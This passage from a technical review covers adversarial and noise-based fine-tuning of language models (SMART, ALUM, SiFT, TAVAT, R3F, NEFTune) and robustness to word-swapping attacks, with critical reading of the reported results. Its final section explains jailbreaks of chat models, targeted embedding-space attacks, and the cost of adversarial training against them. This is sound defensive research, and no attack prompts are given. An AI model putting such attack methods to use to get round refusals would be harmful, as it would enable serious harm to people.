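with μ = 1. Here θ̃ is a running average of past parameters, and both models read the clean text. Jiang and colleagues call the approach Bregman proximal point optimisation, after a family of distance-like measures that includes the KL divergence. An ordinary proximal method would penalise the distance between old and new parameters. This one penalises the distance between old and new predictions, so the model may move freely in directions that do not affect its answers.

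The running average matters because SMART takes only one optimiser step per round, whereas in principle each round minimises the whole loss while staying near the previous parameters. If θ̃ were the previous parameters, that step would start at the penalty's minimum, where its gradient is zero, so (apart from dropout) the penalty would have no effect. The average lags behind the current model, which gives the penalty a nonzero gradient.

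On small tasks, the parameter average lags far behind the current model. Each update keeps 99% of the old average during the first tenth of training and 99.9% after that. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so six epochs with a batch size of 16 make about 940 updates. At the end, the average still gives roughly 17% of its weight to the parameters from before fine-tuning, so on such a task the regularisation term works, to a fair degree, by keeping the model close to its starting point.

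This adds three forward and three backward passes to each update. Training takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, similar to three-step FreeLB, and uses about twice the GPU memory.

### SMART against PGA and FreeLB

Jiang and colleagues compared SMART on RoBERTa-large with the scores Zhu and colleagues had published for PGA and FreeLB. The table gives results on the development sets.

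| Task | Ordinary | PGA | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| STS-B | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

SMART has the highest score on five of these seven tasks, and FreeLB leads on CoLA and QQP. The result on the eighth task, MRPC, is unclear because the two papers label FreeLB's score of 91.4 differently. Jiang and colleagues list it as F1, which would put SMART ahead by 0.7 points with its F1 of 92.1. Zhu and colleagues had labelled it as accuracy, which would put SMART behind by 2.2 points with its accuracy of 89.2.

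The largest lead is on RTE, but it is 3.9 points on 276 examples, or about eleven answers. The results also aren't directly comparable. Zhu's numbers are medians of five runs, with a spread of about one point on RTE. Jiang and colleagues report one number per task without a spread, after trying three values of λ and several learning rates and batch sizes. A lead of three times the spread is unlikely to be pure luck, but some of it may come from choosing settings that suited those 276 examples.

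Results on the hidden test labels support the same conclusion. On the RTE test set of about 3,000 examples, a single RoBERTa model with SMART scored 87.9, compared with 88.2 for RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.7 for FreeLB. On CoLA the three scores were 65.1, 67.8 and 68.0, and overall they were 88.4, 88.5 and 88.8. The comparison favours ordinary fine-tuning and FreeLB, because both of those submissions were ensembles and Zhu's group had first fine-tuned its RTE models on the much larger MNLI. But an ensemble seldom adds several points, and SMART's RTE score fell by four points between the development set and the test set, while FreeLB's did not fall. The single SMART model beat both ensembles on three other tasks (SST-2, MRPC and STS-B).

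### Where the gain comes from

Jiang and colleagues also removed SMART's two additions one at a time, using the smaller BERT-base model.

| BERT-base, development sets | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART without the regulariser | SMART without the proximal term | Full SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
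| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the adversarial regulariser accounts for most of the gain. Removing it lowers accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, and the proximal term alone adds only 0.3 points to ordinary fine-tuning.

On RTE, by contrast, SMART gains 7.7 points and keeps 7.3 of them without the adversarial regulariser, a difference of one example out of 276. Removing the proximal term instead leaves the gain unchanged. Each addition alone produces almost the whole gain, so it is hard to credit the gain to the search for a worst-case perturbation. A more likely explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning on RTE was going badly, and anything that steadied it would have helped. Mosbach and colleagues later found this kind of failure in BERT on RTE, and repaired much of it with longer training and a corrected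 optimiser. Jiang and colleagues themselves used an optimiser with a similar correction in some of their runs.

Training on several related tasks at once helped far more on RTE. A BERT model trained this way scored 79.1 without SMART and 81.2 with it. On MNLI, the combination scored 85.7, almost the same as SMART alone.

Evidence for smoothing itself comes from MNLI's ambiguous examples. Five people labelled each one, and they often disagreed. SMART improved RoBERTa's accuracy at every level of agreement, most of all where the annotators disagreed most. The probabilities from the model trained with SMART were also closer to the spread of human answers. Both results are roughly what one would hope for from a loss that discourages abrupt changes in the prediction.

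### ALUM: the loss in pre-training

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, an overlapping team at Microsoft (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used the virtual adversarial loss in pre-training as well as fine-tuning. They call their method ALUM.

The label-free target is particularly useful in pre-training, where the "true label" for a missing word is the word the author wrote, though another would often do just as well. An adversarial loss on the true label trains the model to predict that one word even under perturbation, while the virtual label preserves the model's distribution over all the plausible words. Liu and colleagues found that pre-training benefited from a large regulariser weight λ, which they set to 10 for pre-training and 1 for fine-tuning.

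"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" (ALUM, 2020) drops SMART's proximal term because it made training slow. It instead uses ordinary training for the first half of the steps and adversarial training for the rest, and reports that this schedule made the proximal term largely unnecessary. It keeps SMART's radius, step size, random start and single ascent step.

SMART divides the gradient by its largest entry before taking the step, but ALUM's pseudocode does not. At a distance of 10⁻⁵ from the clean input, the gradient of the divergence is tiny, about H times the random start. Without the division, a step of 10⁻³ times that gradient would hardly move δ unless H had eigenvalues near 1,000, and the model would in effect train on random noise. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with the same software toolkit that SMART uses, so the division is probably missing only from the printed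 pseudocode.

The ALUM experiments compared three BERT-base models trained on Wikipedia. The first had a million ordinary steps, and the ALUM model had 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 500,000 adversarial ones. An adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so the third model, a control for training time, had 1.6 million ordinary steps. At that ratio, 1.25 million would have matched the ALUM model's training time, so the comparison if anything favours ordinary training. All three models were then fine-tuned in the same way, without perturbations.

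| Test | Ordinary, 1M steps | Ordinary, 1.6M steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI, test set (accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag, development set (accuracy) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

SQuAD tests question answering about a passage of text. The last three rows are tests of robustness. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool strong models, AddSent adds a misleading sentence to SQuAD's passages, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a short text from among wrong endings chosen to deceive models. ALUM beats the longer ordinary run on every test, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, and the gains on the three harder tests are larger than the gain on MNLI. This is better evidence than most of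 the fine-tuning results because the longer run controls for extra computation. Extra computation alone would account for about half of the improvement on SQuAD 1.1, but only about a fifth on HellaSwag.

Liu and colleagues also continued the pre-training of RoBERTa for 100,000 steps. More ordinary pre-training raised RoBERTa-large's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. On the other GLUE tasks the gains were small, at 0.7 points on RTE and 0.4 on CoLA, and the STS-B score fell by 0.3. On ANLI, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. The cause of that gain is less certain, because the baseline comes from the paper that introduced ANLI and there is no control with longer ordinary pre-training. SMART had already reached 57.1% on the same test by changing only the fine-tuning. Using ALUM and SMART together added about one more point on ANLI's development set.

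On images, improving robustness had reduced clean accuracy, but here both improved. Liu and colleagues offer two guesses and test neither. The earlier conflicts arose in supervised training, and unlabelled data may remove them. Perturbed embeddings may also stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do. A simpler possibility is that the image and language robustness tests measure different things. ANLI and HellaSwag are fixed collections of hard examples, and a model that is better at language will do better on them, whereas PGA in the TRADES experiments searches for the weaknesses of the trained model.

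### DeBERTa: perturbing normalised embeddings

Some word embeddings have much larger norms than others, so a perturbation of fixed size ε is relatively larger for some words than for others. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, found that the norms vary more in larger models, and that this made adversarial fine-tuning unstable at billions of parameters. To fine-tune DeBERTa, a BERT-like model that keeps a word's content and its position in separate vectors, they proposed scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), which normalises each word's embedding and then perturbs the normalised vector.

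SiFT, the fine-tuning method in the DeBERTa paper, normalises word embeddings before perturbing them. The idea comes from layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. The vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1), so the same perturbation has the same relative size for both words. The paper gives no formula and calls the results "stochastic vectors", a term that usually means lists of probabilities. Miyato's group had also normalised embeddings in 2016, but with a mean and standard deviation computed over the whole vocabulary instead of within each word.

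SiFT is best known for its use in the largest DeBERTa, the first single model to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. This DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9, against 89.8 for people and 89.3 for T5, which has 11 billion parameters. The DeBERTa paper by He and colleagues reports no SuperGLUE score without SiFT, so it doesn't show how much SiFT contributed, though even a small contribution could account for the 0.1-point lead over the human score.

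He and colleagues compare the 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without SiFT on GLUE's development sets. SiFT raised scores on all eight tasks, by 2.6 points on RTE (93.9 to 96.5), 1.5 on CoLA, 1.2 on MRPC and 0.3 to 0.5 on the other five. The gains were again largest on the smallest datasets, and the RTE gain amounts to about seven examples. BERT-base's gain on RTE could be explained by the idea that anything that stabilises training would rescue a failing run, but that explanation fits less well here because the baseline was strong. The paper also reports that normalising the embeddings improved performance substantially, and more so in larger models, but it gives no comparison between perturbing normalised and ordinary embeddings.

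### TAVAT: a bound for each token

DeBERTa normalises word embeddings before perturbing them. Li and Qiu's TAVAT instead allows larger perturbations for some words than for others. This section includes it because of how it treats the norm ball, although its loss, which builds on FreeLB, uses the true label.

Li and Qiu objected to FreeLB's single limit on perturbation size for the whole text and to its random start. Unlike a single pixel, a word such as "not" carries similar information wherever it appears, so a perturbation that was harmful in one text is a good starting guess in the next. Their method, TAVAT, therefore keeps a table with one perturbation vector for each word in the vocabulary. For each batch, it looks up the vectors for the words in the text, improves them with the usual ascent steps, and writes the results back to the table.

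The limit on each word works through a scaling factor. Let ηᵢ be the perturbation of word i. Then

nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / (the largest ‖ηⱼ‖ in the text)

ηᵢ ← nᵢ · ( ηᵢ + α·gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ )

where gᵢ is the gradient for that word alone. Afterwards the method projects the whole perturbation back into a ball of radius ε. Suppose three words have perturbations of length 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the step size α is 0.1, and every gradient points the same way as the perturbation it updates. The factors are 0.75, 1 and 0.25, and the new lengths are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.05. The longest perturbation grows and the shortest shrinks.

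Li and Qiu's formula rescales each gradient to length 1, so the gradient's size has no effect, although they describe the method as allowing larger perturbations for words with larger gradients. A word is allowed a larger perturbation if its perturbation is already long, which happens when its gradients keep pointing in the same direction from one text to the next. The method also adds FreeLB's ordinary perturbation for the whole text.

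On BERT-base, TAVAT scored 74.0 on RTE's development set, against 70.0 for FreeLB and 63.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On CoLA the scores were 62.0, 58.9 and 54.7. Each half of the method helped by itself. RTE accuracy was 72.5 with the word table but no limit per word, and 73.0 with the limit but no table. Li and Qiu's ordinary baseline scores are identical to Jiang's on all eight tasks, so their results are at least comparable with those of SMART, which scored 71.2 on RTE and 59.1 on CoLA.

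As with SMART, TAVAT's lead over FreeLB shrank on the test sets, to 0.9 points on RTE and 1.4 on CoLA. TAVAT did worse than FreeLB on STS-B and on one of the two MNLI test sets. Its overall GLUE score was 80.9, compared with 78.3 for ordinary BERT-base and 79.4 for Zhu's own FreeLB submission.

In a side experiment, Li and Qiu added the finished word table to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned without perturbations. RTE accuracy rose from 63.5 to 72.0 with the table learned on RTE, to 69.0 with one learned on MRPC, and to 70.0 with one learned on CoLA. They conclude that the table holds general knowledge that improves the embeddings. That may be so, but the same treatment raised the MRPC score by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. The RTE baseline is probably poor, since three different tables each improved on it by more than five points.

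TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, reduced a TAVAT model's accuracy on film reviews to 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT. The attack had to change 17.3% of the words for TAVAT, compared with 6.1% for BERT, and needed nearly twice as many queries, but it still succeeded on most reviews.

### A later attempt with SMART

Few people outside these groups have published a separate test of SMART's regulariser. In *BERTer*, a small Stanford course project, Saligram and Lanpouthakoun (2024) trained a single BERT model on sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and sentence similarity, using the adversarial regulariser without the proximal term. Only paraphrase detection improved, from 36.9% to 48.5%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 31.4% to 25.3%, and the similarity correlation from 0.199 to 0.123.

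The result is weak evidence against SMART, because the models performed very poorly. Saligram and Lanpouthakoun noticed that many of them gave every pair of sentences the same answer. On their data, always answering "not a paraphrase" scores about 63%, and always answering "paraphrase" scores about 37%, which is almost exactly their baseline. The regulariser's one success was still worse than always answering "not a paraphrase". Their sentiment baseline of 31.4% was also far below the 51.9% they got by fine-tuning the same kind of model on sentiment alone.

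## Better accuracy or real defence: tests from 2020 to 2023

FreeLB and SMART raised scores on ordinary text, but it remained unclear whether the gradient search was responsible. There was also little evidence on whether training with perturbed embeddings helps against an attacker, who can change words but usually can't alter the embeddings directly. Several groups studied both questions between 2020 and 2023.

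### Fine-tuning with random noise

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept SMART's loss but dropped its search for an adversarial perturbation. Their method, R3F, penalises the symmetrised KL divergence between the model's prediction p on a text's embeddings and its prediction p̃ on the same embeddings plus random noise δ. They draw each entry of δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, or uniformly between −10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. A variant, R4F, also limits how much the final classification layer can amplify a change in its input.

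In the R3F paper's count, ordinary fine-tuning takes three units of computation per update, R3F takes four, and SMART or FreeLB with one ascent step takes six. The figure for R3F looks low, because both p and p̃ depend on the parameters and training has to send gradients back through both passes. The finer count from the image papers gives six units for R3F and eight for SMART, so R3F's advantage is smaller.

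The scores below are for RoBERTa-large on the development sets. "Improved" fine-tuning trains for longer and uses the corrected optimiser that Mosbach's group also recommended.

| Task | Ordinary | Improved | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 68.0 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

On MNLI, R3F and SMART tied at 91.1. On RTE, R3F, which uses random noise, scored 88.5, below SMART's published 92.0. The comparison with FreeLB favours R3F, because R3F's scores are the best of ten runs while FreeLB's are medians of five. But Aghajanyan and colleagues, who developed R3F, also ran SMART on three tasks with ten random seeds each, and R3F had better best and median results.

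These results are hard to explain by smoothness alone. On a two-class task, the matrix H has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so random noise has on average 1/N of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length, where N is the number of embedding values. For a 100-token text in RoBERTa-large, N is 102,400, and the weight λ in these experiments was at most 5, far too small to make up the difference. If SMART's gains had come from stability in the worst direction, R3F, which uses random noise, should have gained almost nothing.

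Aghajanyan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning destroys general knowledge from pre-training, which they call representational collapse, and that their regulariser preserves it. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained only a new final layer for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F did best on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning did worst. This supports the idea that the regulariser preserves something useful, but doesn't show that the noise is responsible. The experiments also used dropout, and if the two passes switched off different units, the loss also penalised the resulting disagreement, which was probably much larger than the disagreement caused by noise at 10⁻⁵. Using the same dropout mask for both passes would separate the two effects.

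### Noise in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of requests and good responses, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the embeddings during this stage. It draws each entry of the noise δ uniformly between −α/√N and α/√N, which is FreeLB's random start with α in place of ε. The model then trains on the ordinary loss at the noisy embeddings, without a divergence term, an ascent step or extra computation.

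AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model, on the Alpaca instruction set gave a win rate of 29.8%, and adding noise with α = 5 raised it to 64.7%. On three other instruction sets, the gains were 7.5 to 9.3 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

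Part of the gain comes from length. The noise nearly tripled the average length of the Alpaca model's answers, from 375 to 1,062 characters, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. To test this effect, Jain and colleagues prompted an ordinary LLaMA-1 model for long and comprehensive answers, which raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%. Forcing it to write at least 250 tokens raised the rate only to 38.6%, although its answers were then slightly longer than those of the noise-trained model, which reached 62.0%. The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers by hand and chose the noise-trained model's answer in 75% of the pairs that were not ties. GPT-4 chose it in 93% of direct comparisons, so its judgments probably overstate the gain.

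In at least one test, NEFTune also beat FreeLB, which uses a gradient search. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-1 scored 62.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on one instruction set, 63.5% with FreeLB after a search for good settings, and 67.5% with NEFTune.

Jain and colleagues think the noise reduces overfitting, though they say they have no conclusive explanation. The noise-trained model had a clearly higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. It also copied fewer word sequences from the training answers.

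### What changed since the earlier noise experiments

Miyato's groups had found that random noise worked clearly less well than a search for adversarial perturbations, on both images and text. The later experiments differ from theirs in several ways, and none of these studies tested the differences one at a time.

Models such as LLaMA-2 are far larger than Miyato's LSTM and start from much more pre-training. The LSTM was also pre-trained to predict the next word, but only on the reviews themselves, while LLaMA-2 was pre-trained on about two trillion tokens. In Miyato's work, the perturbations had to shape a decision boundary from limited data. In fine-tuning, a regulariser may only need to stop a capable model from forgetting what it learned in pre-training or memorising a small dataset, and many mild perturbations might do that.

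The radii also differ widely. Miyato's ε of 5 was about 2% of the length of an average review's embeddings. R3F's noise has a length of about 0.003 on a 100-token text, and NEFTune's is about 2.9 at α = 5. The models' embeddings have different scales, so these lengths are not directly comparable. The exact size seems to matter little for NEFTune. On Alpaca, α = 5, 10 and 15 gave win rates of 62.6%, 61.2% and 61.9% with ChatGPT as the judge, against 48.3% without noise. A judge's preference between two answers is also a very different measure from classification error.

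Noise is less likely to be enough for defence, since an attacker searches for the worst change. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) altered words instead of embeddings at every training step. Random alterations made models much more robust. They worked better than the usual practice of attacking a finished model once and retraining it, and took about a tenth of the training time. Searching for harmful alterations at every step took longer but improved robustness significantly on three datasets.

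### Accuracy when an attacker swaps words

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten published defences and one of their own against the same attacks. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News (short news texts sorted by topic) and on IMDB reviews, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each with TextFooler, TextBugger, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words. Each attack could try at most 50 candidate replacements per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a review. The defences had no access to the attacker's list of synonyms.

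| Training of BERT | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| PGA | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% |
| Attacked texts added to the training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

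The published embedding methods improved robustness somewhat without lowering clean accuracy. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB, takes more ascent steps and never projects the perturbation back into a ball. It did best against TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets, but against BERT-Attack on AG News it scored 41.8%, slightly below FreeLB's 43.9%.

They then varied the radius on AG News:

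| Radius ε | PGA, clean | PGA, TextFooler | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 95.4% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 95.5% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% |

Removing the limit altogether gave the same results as ε = 1. Each ascent step has a fixed length α, so t steps can move the perturbation at most tα, and a limit larger than that has no effect. The number of steps then determines the size of the search region. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGA and 30 for FreeLB. Defence therefore needed more steps than clean accuracy did, which helps explain why methods tuned on GLUE protected so little. Thirty steps of FreeLB also take about 30 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

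These figures apply only to the attacks tested. SAFER, a defence that combines predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text, had 31.8% accuracy against TextFooler on AG News when Li and colleagues averaged the copies' scores, and 78.6% when the copies voted. Voting hides the small changes in score that guide the attack, so a different attack might undo much of that gain. Li and colleagues therefore used averaging in their main comparison.

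### Small radii and checked examples

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, a controlled study of BERT, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared embedding training with training on altered text, using IMDB and a set of short film reviews (MR). Their results for embedding training were less encouraging. The attack success rates below are averages over four word-swapping attacks, and lower is better.

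| Training of BERT | MR, clean | MR, attack success | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 63.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings, true label | 86.6% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 66.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings, virtual label | 86.5% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 71.4% |
| Word swaps chosen by BERT-Attack | 84.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 52.6% |
| Texts translated and translated back | 85.0% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 41.6% |

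Training on perturbed embeddings gave the best clean accuracy with true labels but almost no protection, and on IMDB it made the attacks more successful. Word swaps gave more protection but lower clean accuracy, and training with them on IMDB took about 1,500 minutes, compared with about 160 for perturbed embeddings. The radius probably explains most of the conflict with FreeLB++. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of 0.003 with three steps, and in Li's experiments PGA gained less than three points against TextFooler even at 0.01. Altinisik and colleagues treat their two embedding methods as basic versions that later refinements should improve on, but the small radius is a separate limitation.

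Automatic attacks also often change what a text means, a flaw that affects both studies. Human annotators checked the output of such attacks for *Adversarial GLUE*, and at least four of five agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the examples. Some of the accuracy that models lose under attack may therefore come from texts whose correct label has changed or become unclear.

On the checked examples, FreeLB's average was almost identical to ordinary RoBERTa-large's, but results varied widely by type of example. FreeLB did worse on four of the five kinds of word-level change, scoring 51.95% against 56.54% on swaps of similar words, for example. It did much better on some examples written by people, scoring 64.91% against 35.09% on passages with a misleading extra sentence, although that category has only 57 examples. SMART raised RoBERTa's average from 50.21% to 53.71% and improved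 its score on all five kinds of word-level change, but it lowered BERT's average from 33.68% to 30.29%. These gains are small given that the benchmark kept only examples that fooled ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, which should favour any model trained differently. *InfoBERT* (2020) had described FreeLB's gains in robustness as large.

### Why clean accuracy rises for text and falls for images

The best-supported explanation is that text researchers used mild perturbations, which act as a regulariser and help when a large model learns from little data, whereas strong perturbations make the training task too hard. In Li's experiments, clean accuracy rose and then fell as the search for perturbations went further. Text models also lose accuracy when they are trained to resist actual word changes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), training a small network to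 resist every allowed substitution lowered its clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. The robustly trained network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a sign of underfitting. Kurakin's group had explained the accuracy loss on ImageNet in much the same way.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, suspected instead that text benefits from being discrete. Misspelled words occur in real life, unlike images with adversarial pixel noise. To test this on images, they used a generative model to rebuild each perturbed image from a fixed vocabulary of visual "words". Training on the rebuilt images raised the clean accuracy of a standard ImageNet network from 76.13% to 76.52%, and its accuracy after a one-step attack from 12.19% to 30.66%. Clean accuracy rose only slightly, but ordinary adversarial training usually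 lowers it by many points.

The experiment supports the view that realistic perturbations do less harm, but it doesn't explain the results for text. Perturbed embeddings are not discrete, since they don't correspond to actual words, yet in Altinisik's comparison they raised clean accuracy while real word swaps lowered it.

A related explanation concerns the data manifold, the comparatively small set of inputs that could occur. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built images of letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images were possible. Ordinary adversarial examples left that set almost at a right angle. When they searched for adversarial examples only among possible images, training on those examples improved accuracy on new images. Liu's group had guessed that perturbed embeddings stay closer to realistic inputs than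 perturbed pixels do, which would fit this explanation, but nobody in these studies measured it for text.

Normalisation may also explain part of the difference between images and text. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread over a batch, and adversarial images shift these statistics. Mao and colleagues found that the statistics for their rebuilt images were closer to those for clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) describes a way to raise clean accuracy by training on adversarial examples, with separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images. BERT-like models normalise each token's vector by itself, so clean and perturbed texts can't disturb each other in this way. However, normalisation can't explain why embedding perturbations beat word swaps within the same model.

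Altinisik and colleagues found that embedding training often gave neurons in BERT a clearer grammatical role. Among the words that most activated the neurons associated with adjectives, the share that were adjectives rose from 13% to 60%, but the equivalent share for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to 0%. This evidence is weak because each category had only 5 to 18 words, and it describes a change in the model without explaining why results differ for images.

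### The ball and the words an attacker can use

A ball around a text's embeddings contains points that no text can produce, and training on them can waste effort or lower accuracy. The ball may also exclude texts that an attacker can write, which would leave a gap in the defence.

For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "film" at (0, 0) and its substitutes "movie" at (3, 4) and "picture" at (6, 0), which are 5 and 6 away. A ball of radius 1 around "film" contains neither substitute, and no word substitution can reach any point in it except the centre. A ball of radius 6 contains both, but if "firm" is at (−2, −3), only 3.6 away, the ball contains that word too. Training the model to give the same answer throughout the larger ball would teach it to ignore the real change in meaning from "film" to "firm".

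The total distance grows with the number of words replaced. If an attacker replaces 13 words of a 44-word news text, the most that Li's limit allowed, and each replacement is at a distance of 5 from the original word, the whole text moves by √(13 · 5²), or about 18.

Training inside a small ball can still help outside it. Suppose "movie" is 5 units away, the loss rises by 0.3 per unit in that direction, and training within radius 1 lowers this to 0.1. If the loss rises linearly all the way, swapping in "movie" now adds 0.5 to the loss instead of 1.5. But if the loss curves upwards beyond the ball, the training gives no such protection.

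In *NEFTune*, Jain and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples, looked up the nearest word to each noisy vector, and found no changed words up to α = 15. This does not show that all other words are farther away than the length of the noise. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction of any particular neighbour, so it can be longer than the distance to the next word and still leave the original word nearest.

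Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced the ball with the convex hull of a word's substitutes, the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. In the example, the hull is the triangle between "film", "movie" and "picture". Its area is 12, compared with 113 for the disc of radius 6. For real word vectors projected onto two dimensions, the hull filled on average 8.4% of the smallest ball that held all the substitutes. Their search adjusts the weights to raise the KL divergence from the clean prediction, as in Miyato's loss, and a penalty pushes the weights towards a single real word.

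They tested this on IMDB against an attack that evolves a population of altered texts. Under attack, an LSTM's accuracy was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with perturbations in a ball around each word and 79.0% with the hull. Its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.6% with the ball and 82.5% with the hull. For BERT, the hull raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

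The hull depends on a list of substitute words, and in these tests the defender and the attacker used the same list. Li and colleagues found that the method's accuracy against TextFooler on AG News fell from 39.0% with the attacker's list to 28.2% with a different one. Ordinary FreeLB, which needs no list, reached 31.6%.

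## Adversarial training of chat models in embedding space, 2024–2025

The defences of 2020 to 2023 protected classifiers against attackers who swap words in a given text. Chat models are language models trained to answer requests but to refuse those for help with serious harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. Because the attacker can write anything around the harmful request, a list of substitute words covers few of the possible attacks.

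FreeLB and SMART used perturbations to raise accuracy on ordinary text. For chat models, researchers instead want a low attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a stated attack. They also want the model to stay useful, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

Raising the loss on the correct answer also makes less sense for chat models than for classifiers. If a classifier can only label a film review positive or negative, pushing it away from the right label pushes it toward the wrong one. But a chat model can fail to refuse in countless ways, and most of them, such as writing gibberish, are harmless. Most methods for chat models therefore use a targeted attack, which looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply most likely. In 2013, Szegedy's group similarly looked for the smallest change that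 produced a chosen wrong label.

### Why searching over text is slow

The direct way to train a chat model adversarially is to attack it with real text during training and teach it to refuse. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) trains this way. Finding effective attacks is difficult because tokens are discrete and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with length. Gradients give only a rough guide, so the search has to run the model on many candidates. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) call R2D2 the first adversarial training method that made large language models more robust to a variety of attacks. They compared its computational requirements with those of CAT and CAPO, their own two methods, which perturb embeddings instead of text.

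| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to find one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Parameter updates in a run | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in a whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A pass here is one forward or backward run of the model on one text. The paper's headline saving of 299 times is for CAPO, and the same figures give about 708 times for CAT. At the update speeds the researchers measured on a single GPU, R2D2's updates would take about 36 days in total and CAT's about 42 minutes.

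The saving in GPU time is large but probably smaller than the pass counts suggest, because a GPU can process many candidate texts at once. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that R2D2 took more than 700 times as many passes as their method but only about 36 times as many GPU hours.

### The objective of CAT

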